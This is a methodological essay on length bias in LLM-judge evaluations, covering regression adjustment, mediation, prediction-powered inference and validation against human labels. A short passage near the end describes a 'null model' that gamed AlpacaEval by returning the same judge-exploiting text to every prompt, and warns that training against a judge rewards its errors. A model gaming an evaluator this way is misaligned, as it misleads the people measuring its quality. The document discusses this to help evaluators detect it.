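In the clinical benchmark, much of the slope may reflect real content. The judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. If it was equally accurate for concise and detailed answers, most of the extra points came from criteria that the longer answers really met. But the physicians checked only one model's answers to laboratory cases. They did not compare the judge's accuracy across the three prompts, so the judge could have been more lenient with detailed answers.

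OpenAI says that longer answers can contain valuable information, but that unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. A penalty may therefore be reasonable even when the judge is accurate, to account for the extra reading time. However, OpenAI bases the penalty rate on how quickly scores rise when its models write more, not on the value of readers' time.

This makes the slope better suited to reducing gameability than to measuring length bias. Subtracting it cancels, on average, the points that the models in the experiment gained when asked for more detail, whether those points came from useful additions or from the judge's mistakes.

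Researchers could estimate the judge's length bias by having physicians grade the concise and detailed answers as well. If the judge's scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters and the physicians' scores rose by 0.045, the difference of 0.013 would estimate the judge's bias, assuming the physicians are not biased towards length themselves. Subtracting the full 0.058 would remove more than four times the estimated bias.

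## What does adjustment do to a comparison of traits?

Evaluators often compare two models on a trait, or one model before and after a change. If the answers differ in length, the raw difference in scores shows how the score changes when users switch from one set of answers to the other. The length-adjusted difference estimates how much the scores would differ if both sets were equally long. When the effect of length on the score is partly bias and partly a real difference in the trait, neither figure equals the difference in the trait.

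### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a change is the whole difference it makes to the score, including any part that arises because the answers became longer or shorter. The direct effect is the difference it makes while length stays the same. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes a standard way to estimate both with two regressions. In their simplest form they are

score = constant + (total effect) · change

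score = constant + a · change + b · length

where "change" is 1 for answers from the changed model and 0 for the others. In the second regression, a is the direct effect and b is the effect of one more unit of length. If the change lengthens answers by d units on average, the raw difference is

total effect = a + b · d

Suppose a is 0.2, the new answers are 100 words longer, and each word adds 0.003 points. The raw difference is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the length-adjusted difference is 0.2.

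The two sides are exactly equal when both regressions are linear and use least squares. The coefficients of a logistic regression, the usual choice for pairwise verdicts, do not add up in this way. VanderWeele explains that when the outcome is common, adding a variable to a logistic regression tends to enlarge the other coefficients, even if that variable is not a confounder. A win is a common outcome unless one model almost always loses. Adding length can therefore enlarge the model's coefficient enough to offset the reduction from adjusting for length, so that length appears to explain nothing. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing predicted win rates instead of coefficients, as Dubois and colleagues do.

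An evaluator can also hold length fixed in more than one way. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes a controlled direct effect from a natural one. For a controlled direct effect, the evaluator sets every answer to one chosen length, such as 200 words. For a natural direct effect, each answer from the changed model gets the length that the original model's answer would have had. The two are equal if every effect is linear and an extra word changes the score by the same amount in both models' answers. Otherwise, the direct effect depends on the length at which the evaluator compares the models.

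### The difference that evaluators want

Pearl's examples include lawsuits over hiring discrimination. A court wants to know whether the employer would have made the same decision about an equally qualified applicant of another sex or race, so it asks for the direct effect of sex or race and leaves out any effect that comes through qualifications.

An evaluator of helpfulness can't leave out everything that comes through length, because some of it may be help. In the causal diagram, b is αγ + β, where αγ is the part due to the trait and β is length bias. This gives three different quantities:

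raw difference = a + αγ · d + β · d

adjusted difference = a

wanted difference = a + αγ · d

The raw difference includes the bias, while the adjusted difference omits a real change in the trait. (All three assume that a reflects only the trait. If the changed model also uses more headings and the judge likes headings, a contains that error too.)

Pearl calls an effect along a chosen set of paths a path-specific effect, and notes that identifying one requires much stricter conditions than identifying ordinary direct and indirect effects. The wanted difference is path-specific because it includes the path from length through the trait to the score but not the direct path from length to the score. The two regressions give a, b and d, but not how b splits into αγ and β.

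### When the two results bracket the answer

An evaluator who doesn't know the split may still be able to tell that the wanted difference lies between the raw and adjusted differences. The table continues the example, in which a is 0.2 and the new answers are 100 words longer.

| Trait part of 100 words | Bias part of 100 words | Raw difference | Adjusted difference | Wanted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
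| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the first three rows, the wanted difference lies between the raw and adjusted differences or equals one of them. The distance from the adjusted difference to the wanted one is αγ · d, and from the wanted one to the raw one it is β · d. The raw and adjusted differences therefore bracket the wanted one whenever αγ and β have the same sign or one of them is zero, whether the change made answers longer or shorter.

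In the last two rows, the raw and adjusted differences do not bracket the true one. In the fourth row, the extra text makes answers slightly worse but the judge rewards it, as some weaker judges do with empty elaboration, so removing the whole effect of length corrects too little. In the fifth, the extra text is useful but the judge marks answers down for being long. The raw difference is already too small, and the adjustment increases the error.

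When the bracket holds and the raw and adjusted differences have the same sign, the evaluator knows which model has more of the trait, but not how much more. If the raw difference were 0.5 and the adjusted difference −0.1, which model has more would depend on the split. Sampling error widens the range, so a cautious evaluator would use the outer ends of the two confidence intervals.

The sign of αγ must be correct for the text that this change added or removed, because additions of the same length can differ in value, as in the bleach example.

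Adjusting for length changes some comparisons much more than others. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares patient stories that a model wrote from a structured account of the patient's thinking with stories from an unconstrained prompt. Across 15,000 stories, adding the logarithm of the word count to the regression left 92.4% of the difference in ratings of coping strategies and 93.7% of the difference in ratings of appraisals. But the difference in ratings of threat collapsed when the stories had similar lengths.

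### An example from empathy

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tested whether directions in a model's internal states control how much empathy its answers express. The study separates cognitive empathy (conveying an understanding of the person's experience) from affective empathy (responding with warmth). Like the length probe for reward models, the direction for cognitive empathy is a difference between average internal states, in this case between 100 examples high in cognitive empathy and 100 low in it.

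Jisun then removed the cognitive-empathy direction from Gemma-2-9b at every layer while the model answered 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional. For comparison, the model also answered them with each of five random directions removed. GPT-4o rated all the answers from 1 to 7. Removing the cognitive-empathy direction lowered the average cognitive rating by 0.404 points relative to the random removals, but it also cut the average answer from 100.2 words to 65.9.

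Jisun fitted three regressions to see how much of the drop came from length. The third also gave each prompt its own average score, so it compared answers to the same prompt. A separate classifier, trained on human labels of empathy, scored the answers from 0 to 2.

| Regression | GPT-4o, cognitive empathy | GPT-4o, affective empathy | Classifier, cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
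| With length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| With length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

GPT-4o's cognitive rating rose by 0.0067 points for each extra word. The answers were 34.3 words shorter, so length accounts for 34.3 × 0.0067, or about 0.23 points, of the drop. Subtracting this from the total drop of 0.404 leaves the 0.173 in the second row.

Removing the direction lowered cognitive empathy by 0.173 points on GPT-4o's scale if the whole slope is length bias, by the full 0.404 if the slope is entirely due to the trait, and by about 0.29 if it is split evenly between the two. A value within this range is plausible because it takes words to describe what someone is going through, but the regression does not test this. Jisun describes GPT-4o as rewarding length, but GPT-4o showed almost no preference for expanded answers in Soumik's test, so much of this slope could be due to the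 content of the longer answers.

With prompt effects included, the adjusted drop of 0.133 is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with either no direct effect or one nearly as large as the raw drop. Together, the raw and adjusted intervals span −0.51 to +0.08. Even the largest drop in that range is about half the one-point change that Jisun treats as practically significant.

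Length can also distort a comparison between two traits in the same answers. Cognitive empathy ratings rose faster with length than affective ones, so the shorter answers lost more on the cognitive scale. This widened the apparent difference in the direction's effect on the two traits. The raw cognitive drop was 0.16 points larger than the affective one, but the gap shrinks to 0.10 points after adjustment for length, or 0.13 with prompt effects.

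The classifier provides better evidence that something other than length changed. Its score did not rise with length; the estimated slope was about −0.003 points per word and was not significant. At that slope, shortening the answers would have raised the score by about 0.10 and hidden part of the drop, so the drop grows from 0.199 to 0.292 when the regression includes length. With prompt effects, the drop returns to 0.193, with an interval for the change in score from −0.35 to −0.03.

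The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. The average answer is longer than that in both conditions, so the classifier's lower scores mostly reflect different openings rather than missing text at the end.

The classifier is still a crude measure of cognitive empathy. It never assigned the middle of its three levels in 617 test cases, and it could not reliably distinguish between the answers in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in understanding. The drop in Gemma's score is nevertheless large, about the same as the gap in classifier scores between answers to emotional and neutral prompts. Six volunteers also judged answers to check what people perceive, but they picked the more understanding answer in only 21 of 47 choices on test pairs, so their judgements were inconclusive. The study therefore supports a drop in one automatic measure of cognitive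 empathy beyond the effect of length, but it does not show that readers would notice the drop.

### Adjusting for a consequence of the change

The bracketing argument has so far assumed that a and b are known. In practice, we estimate them by regression, and both estimates can be wrong because length depends on the change and on other things.

Suppose half of a model's answers mention something specific about the user's situation. Each mention adds 40 words and raises the answer's empathy score by one point. The developer then trains the model to drop 40 words of filler from every answer. The judge's scores stay the same because filler doesn't affect them.

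| | Length before | Length after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific remark | 120 words | 80 words | 5 |
| No specific remark | 80 words | 40 words | 4 |

The raw difference between the models is zero, which is correct. But the old model's 80-word answers have no specific remark and score 4, while the new model's 80-word answers have one and score 5. At equal length, the new model therefore appears to be one point more empathetic. A regression on length gives the same result. Its slope is one point per 40 words, so the adjustment adds a point to the new model's score because its answers are 40 words shorter.

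Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, express this error in a general form. If u is an unmeasured cause of both length and score, and c is its effect on the score, then

adjusted difference = a + c · (average u after the change − average u before it, at the same length)

In the example, a is 0, c is 1, and the averages at 80 words are 1 and 0. Montgomery and colleagues stress that the error can have any size and either sign, and that a larger sample does not remove it. It can arise even in a randomized experiment, because randomization balances u between the two groups overall but not among answers of the same length.

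VanderWeele gives a medical example in which such an adjustment gives an implausible result. In a randomized trial, cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression, but patients who received it also took more antidepressants. Researchers wondered whether the drugs explained the benefit. When VanderWeele added antidepressant use to the regression, the drugs appeared to increase depression, and the therapy's direct effect became larger than its total effect. This is probably because patients in more difficult circumstances were more likely to take antidepressants.

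Matching answers by length has the same problem. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* discusses the birthweight paradox, in which smoking can appear to protect babies when researchers look only at those with a low birth weight. A smoker's baby may be small because of the smoking, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous. Similarly, an 80-word answer may be normal for a model trained to be brief, while one from a model that usually writes long answers may be a refusal or the result of misunderstanding the question.

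Evaluators of language models have an advantage over medical researchers because they can give both models exactly the same prompts. But comparisons within a prompt, like Jisun's last regression, still don't control for causes that vary between answers to the same prompt.

They also leave causes that the change itself affects, and VanderWeele's method assumes there are none. Jisun acknowledges that removing the direction may have changed how specific the answers were. If specific answers are both longer and better rated, adjusting for length would remove part of the loss in empathy the study was trying to measure.

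### Too little overlap in length

In the example with the specific remark, comparing the old and new answers to each prompt would correctly give a raw difference of zero. But because every answer became exactly 40 words shorter, no comparison within a prompt could separate the effect of the training from the effect of losing 40 words. Real training changes affect length less uniformly, though many still make nearly all answers longer or nearly all shorter.

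Jisun met this difficulty in a second check on the classifier's scores. For each prompt, it averaged the five random-removal answers and fitted

difference in score = a + b · difference in length

The direct effect is the value of this line where the difference in length is zero. Removing the direction almost always shortened the answer, so few prompts had a difference near zero and the line had to extend beyond most of the data. The estimate was −0.22, close to the others, but its p-value was 0.06. Jisun calls this estimate a partial extrapolation.

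Extrapolation makes the estimate less precise. For *n* prompts, the standard error of a is approximately

(s / √n) · √(1 + (average length difference / standard deviation of length differences)²)

where *s* is the typical distance of a point from the line. If answers shrink by 34 words on average with a standard deviation of 17, the second factor is √5, so the adjusted difference is about 2.2 times as uncertain as it would be if the average length difference were zero.

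More prompts would reduce this uncertainty but, as with length-controlled win rates, would not make up for lengths missing from the data. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes the same limit in a large survey from New Zealand. Only 2% to 3% of people who did not attend services began attending monthly in a given year, so the survey could not show what would happen if all of them did. Keeping only the prompts where both answers have similar lengths would again select on a consequence of the change.

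A better solution is to create the missing overlap by asking both models for answers of the same length. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, did this after training a Qwen model to write shorter, plainer Korean. The median answer fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han also used two detectors that search for particular wording to measure how often the model gave required investment warnings, such as the risk of losing the money invested, and found that the rate fell by about 22 percentage points.

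Han first added the logarithm of length to a regression, which reversed the sign of the effect, so that at equal length the style-trained model appeared to give more warnings than the original. Han rejected this result because the training itself affected length. The two models' output lengths also barely overlapped, which may have contributed to the reversal.

Han then instructed both models to aim for one of four lengths.

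| Requested length | Change in warnings, looser detector | Change in warnings, stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| No request | −22.3 points | −21.8 points |
| 100 characters | −2.0 points | −1.0 points |
| 200 characters | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| 400 characters | −5.1 points | −3.3 points |
| 800 characters | −5.3 points | −4.4 points |

The differences at 100 and 200 characters are indistinguishable from zero, while those at 400 and 800 are small but statistically significant. No single direct effect describes all four rows. The experiment also contradicts the regression, because the style-trained model did not clearly give more warnings at any requested length.

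These are approximate controlled direct effects, because the models' answers were not always the length Han requested. At the 800-character target, for example, the original model's median answer was 1,062 characters. Han also could not confirm afterwards that the server had used the intended model for each disclosure result.

If the figures are right, most of the 22-point drop came with the shorter answers. A short answer that omits a warning still fails to warn the reader, so the link with length does not make the drop a measurement error. Someone who asks the style-trained model about an investment gets its usual short answer, so the total effect is what matters to that person. An adjusted difference close to zero would hide most of the lost warnings.

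## How can an adjusted score be validated, and how far does the validation carry?

Evaluators can validate an adjusted score by comparing it with gold labels on a sample of the answers they want to measure. A good result applies to the judge, task, trait and kind of answer in that sample, and may not hold for others.

### Why zero correlation with length is not enough

Linear residualization removes a score's correlation with length whether or not the judge was biased, and it can make a good score worse. A zero correlation after adjustment is therefore not evidence that the adjustment corrected a bias.

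Suppose a judge's scores equal the trait exactly, and the trait has a correlation of *r* with length. After residualization, the correlation between score and trait falls from 1 to

√(1 − r²)

If *r* is 0.6, it falls to 0.8. The judge had no length bias, so the adjustment removed only real differences in the trait.

What should be unrelated to length is the judge's error, not its score:

error = adjusted score − gold label

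If the adjusted scores and the labels are on the same scale, an evaluator can take a labelled sample and fit a line that predicts the error (adjusted score minus label) from answer length. A positive slope means the adjusted score still favours long answers. A negative slope means the adjustment lowered their scores too much, as it does with a perfect judge.

### Partial correlation

Another check is to see whether the judge agrees with people among answers of the same length. With *H* for the human ratings, *J* for the judge's scores and *L* for length, the partial correlation is

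(r_HJ − r_HL · r_JL) / √((1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_JL²))

If the judge and the people agreed mainly because both liked longer answers, this would be much lower than the ordinary correlation r_HJ.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, made this comparison for two small judges. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100. The average human rating correlated with length at 0.159.

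| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of judge with length | 0.091 | −0.108 |
| Correlation of judge with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| The same, controlling for length | 0.265 | 0.364 |

Length explains very little of the agreement or disagreement between judges and people. Qwen's correlation rises because Qwen gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, while people gave them slightly higher ones.

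The partial correlation removes length from both the human ratings and the judge's scores, so it does not show whether residualized scores would be closer to the ratings people actually gave. To find that out, an evaluator can adjust only the judge's scores, which removes the factor (1 − r_HL²) from the formula. With Tiwari's figures, the correlation with the human ratings would then be about 0.262 for Llama and 0.359 for Qwen. Residualization would slightly lower this correlation for Llama and slightly raise it for Qwen, although it would bring both judges' correlation with length to zero.

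Correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. Llama's scores were on average 23 points higher than the human ratings and Qwen's were 9.5 points higher, but subtracting a constant from every score would not change any figure in the table. The test covers a narrow range of lengths, since the answers averaged 130 characters and none was longer than 365.

### The trusted-label gate

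Xu and colleagues use gold labels to decide whether to adjust at all. Their trusted-label gate works as follows:

1. Collect trusted verdicts on a few pairs of answers, from people or from a much stronger judge.
2. Rank the answers with and without the correction.
3. Use the correction only if its ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

The evaluator makes this decision separately for each judge, task and feature, such as length or elaboration.

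Xu and colleagues tested the gate with five judges and 60 pools of answers. For each number of labels, they drew 100 different sets of labels per pool, which gave 6,000 decisions. The test included pools where elaboration was unrelated to quality, so correction was appropriate, and pools where it was associated with real quality, so correction would do harm.

| Trusted labels | Correction enabled where appropriate | Correction enabled where harmful | Share of best answers found where appropriate |
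|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | None | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | None | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | None | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | None | 74% |

With ten or more labels, the gate never enabled a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, 100 for each of 60 pools. The decisions about one pool are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 6,000 independent successes, and Xu and colleagues count pools instead. If the gate failed in 6% of all pools, 60 pools without a failure would still occur about 2.4% of the time (0.94⁶⁰), so they put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6%.

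The gate is cautious, so where correction was appropriate, it found 76% of the best answers with 40 labels, compared with 85% when correction was always used. Getting those labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on the whole pool, though an evaluator can reuse the gate's decision for similar pools.

The gate also applies either the full correction or none. In the earlier example, answer B's true lead was 0.4, its raw lead was 0.6 and its adjusted lead was 0.1, so either option would be wrong. With more labels, an evaluator can estimate how much of the correction to apply, then check the result on labels not used in the estimate.

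### Correcting a mean without modelling length

Many evaluations need only the average score of each model's answers. Prediction-powered inference estimates this average from a large set of judge scores and a small random sample of gold labels:

estimated mean = mean judge score + mean of (human label − judge score) in the labelled sample

If the judge scores answers 0.6 points too high on average, the average human score minus the average judge score in a random sample will be about −0.6, and adding this gap to the judge's overall average cancels the error. The evaluator does not need to know whether the error comes from length, formatting or something else. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels, provided the answers people label are chosen at random.

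Suppose the true helpfulness score is 4.5 for long answers and 4.0 for short ones. The judge gives them 5.5 and 4.2, overrating both, but the long ones more. Half of model A's answers are long, compared with 90% of model B's. Ignoring sampling error, the results are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 4.25 | 4.45 | 0.20 |
| Mean judge score | 4.85 | 5.37 | 0.52 |
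| Mean human-minus-judge gap | −0.60 | −0.92 | |
| Judge score plus the model's own gap | 4.25 | 4.45 | 0.20 |
| Judge score plus model A's gap | 4.25 | 4.77 | 0.52 |

The raw difference of 0.52 overstates model B's advantage, while a comparison at equal length would wrongly give zero. Prediction-powered inference gives the correct 0.20 without using length.

The last row shows why each model needs its own labels. An evaluator who labels only model A's answers subtracts 0.60 from both means, so the difference between them doesn't change.

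### How many labels this takes

With *n* judge scores and *m* separate labelled answers, the standard error of the estimate is

√( Var(judge score) / n + Var(human label − judge score) / m )

Suppose the judge's scores and the human labels each have a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores and 200 labels, the standard error is about 0.054, compared with 0.071 from the 200 labels alone. Reaching 0.054 without the judge would take about 340 labels, so using the judge saves about 140 labels.

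If the gap varies more than the labels do, the judge makes the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number λ:

estimated mean = mean human label + λ · (mean judge score on unlabelled answers − mean judge score on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The evaluator chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, and that value is close to 0 for a poor judge.

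Length adjustment can still reduce the number of labels the estimate needs. An evaluator can put length-adjusted scores into either formula in place of raw ones, and if the adjustment brings the scores closer to the labels, the gap between them varies less. A bad adjustment makes the estimate less precise, but the estimated mean remains unbiased as long as the adjustment was fixed in advance.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using between 414 and 494 votes for each comparison, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. In three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, 90% confidence intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone never contained the true win rate over 1,000 random splits. Intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate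 about as often as they should.

But those intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models whose true win rates were between 45% and 52%. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide under the standard formula for a proportion. Because both judges often disagreed with the voters, the method corrected the judges' bias but did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

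*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the approach to search results, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole query.

### When one correction serves several models

Labelling every model's answers is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can fail. His judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, and he summarized their accuracy as

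J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses these error rates to work back from the share of answers the judge accepted to the share that was correct. If both models share the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is simply

raw difference / J

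Since J is below 1, this makes the difference larger. It cannot reverse a difference that points the wrong way.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (a J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

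PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, evaluators should doubt every estimate. He studied marking errors in general, not length bias, but the same problem arises whenever a judge's errors depend on style and the models write in different styles.

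*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a cheaper compromise, which uses labelled answers from one model to fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score and the answer's length. Unlike residualization, this method uses the labels to determine how much length should count. If people also value the extra text, the curve keeps that part of the length effect.

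For each new model, they then label a small sample and test whether

average of (trusted label − predicted label) = 0

If the test fails, the evaluator refits the curve or reports no score for that model. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the curve passed for three new systems and failed for a fourth that the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. The fourth system's trusted labels were on average 0.31 below the prediction. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment shows that the test can detect disagreement with GPT-5 but doesn't show whether it can detect disagreement with people.

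An average can also hide errors that cancel. A curve that overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount would have an average error of zero if the sample contained equal numbers of each. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors within ten groups of answers instead of once overall. Evaluators can group the answers by length to look for remaining length bias.

### When the human raters favour length

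All these tests treat human labels as correct, so they cannot detect a length bias that people share with the judge. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce that bias in its estimate.

Human preferences often correlate with length, though not always strongly. Elhassan and colleagues found that the medical answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a slight difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in its preference data. Neither comparison shows whether people preferred the extra length itself or the content it added.

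Yang and colleagues ran a more informative test with the lawyers in their study of legal work. The better outputs had mostly been longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker output in each pair to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 new verdicts. They assumed that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. The lawyers' preference for the better output then has two parts:

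- **When it is longer:** 50% + other qualities + length
- **When it is shorter:** 50% + other qualities − length

For example, if the better output won 67% of the time when it was longer and 45% when it was shorter, length would account for 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance and other qualities for 6. In the actual data, about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length.

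Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias. Good legal analysis covers exceptions and ambiguities, which takes space, and a weaker output may have improved when the model rewrote it at greater length. Still, the result shows that lawyers' preferences are a poor gold standard for a length adjustment unless the evaluator has another reason to think the extra text was valuable.

Agreement among raters is not enough to validate an adjusted score either. Tiwari's nine raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which rules out much random error but not a preference they all shared. Collecting more labels would not rule out a shared preference either.

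Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking raters about the trait itself rather than which answer they prefer, and giving them the definition that says how added text should count. They can also test the raters as they would test a judge, by mixing in pairs with the same content at two lengths. If raters consistently score the longer version higher when the definition says they shouldn't, their labels need correcting before anyone uses them to validate a judge.

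### When a validation lapses

Changing the judge invalidates the old result, since a length penalty that suits one reward model can overwhelm the scores of another. This change takes the least work to handle because, as Fiedler notes, evaluators can run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled. Evaluating a new model requires new labels because its answers are different.

The judge can also change, because companies sometimes update the models behind their online services without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn. They collected their data within five weeks and did not measure this drift. Evaluators can watch for it by keeping a fixed set of labelled answers and rescoring it periodically.

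A judge's good performance on one task is limited evidence that it will perform well on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by their agreement with the labels of three test sets, and 11 of them moved by at least four places between sets. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers. Performance can also vary widely within one dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's correlation with Tiwari's raters was 0.678 on factual questions and 0.132 on writing tasks, although each figure is based on only 60 answers.

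A new trait needs new labels too, since added text can affect each trait differently. Answers can also fall outside the validated length range. Labels on answers of 100 to 300 words are weak evidence about answers of 1,000 words, where more detail may no longer help readers. Even with the same judge, prompts and trait, a new model may fill its extra length with a different kind of text. This is especially concerning when the length slope is estimated from only a few models, as in the clinical benchmark that used a slope from two models to adjust the scores of ten.

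### Training against the adjusted score

The strongest threat to a validated score is training a model to maximize it. Validation normally uses answers that nobody selected for their scores, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly because the judge is wrong.

Length control prevents only one way of getting such scores. In 2024, researchers obtained a high length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval with a "null model", which gave the same text in reply to every instruction. The text exploited the judge without answering any of the instructions. A correction for length could not detect this, and agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking of ordinary models had not revealed the weakness. Evaluators can look for such weaknesses by including deliberately useless answers in the labelled sample.

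An adjustment can also have a much larger effect in training than in measurement. Weng and colleagues studied a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an answer's reward is 0.1 above average and it gets no bonus for brevity, but bonuses for other answers raise the average by 0.2. The answer is then 0.1 below average, so training makes it less likely.

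Researchers applied an existing length adjustment to stored groups of answers and counted how often it reversed the direction of training. The rate was 11.7% with finely graded rewards and 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Graded rewards are often close together within a group, so a small adjustment can change which answers count as good. The same adjustment might hardly affect a ranking of models whose averages are far apart.

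Some reversals may be improvements, because Weng and colleagues treat the unadjusted reward as quality and that reward may itself favour length. But models trained with two existing length-adjustment methods, which shortened answers by about 30%, kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement achieved by training on quality alone. Models trained with Weng and colleagues' own method, which gives a bonus only to short answers of above-average quality, kept 98% to 102%. GPT-4.1 judged much of this performance, so these figures could contain length bias as well.

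If developers train on an adjusted score, they need new labels on the trained model's answers. They should preferably also test it with a judge that played no part in the training.

### What to report

Readers can assess an adjusted score only if they can see what the adjustment did. A report should include:

- **The raw and adjusted scores**, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, with confidence intervals for both.
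- **The length of each model's answers**, including the spread as well as the average, so that readers can see how much the lengths overlap.
- **The slope, its units and its source**, such as the scores under evaluation, prompts asking for more detail, or gold labels. A nonlinear adjustment needs the fitted curve instead.
- **The definition of the trait**, including whether reading time counts against an answer.
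- **The labels:** who gave them, how many there were, how the evaluator chose the answers and whether they cover every model.
- **The human-minus-judge gap for each model**, and for short and long answers separately.
- **The judge's exact version, its instructions and the date of the evaluation.**

Agreement between a judge and people also needs to be corrected for chance. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. A judge can give consistent scores and still agree poorly with people. Llama-3-8B gave the same score three times running to 97.3% of the answers in Tiwari's study, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.275.

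When these figures show a problem, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claim rather than pick the correction with the most favourable result. For example, if the judge's gap differs between two models and only one of them has labels, the evaluator can report both models' raw scores and lengths but should not say which has more of the trait.
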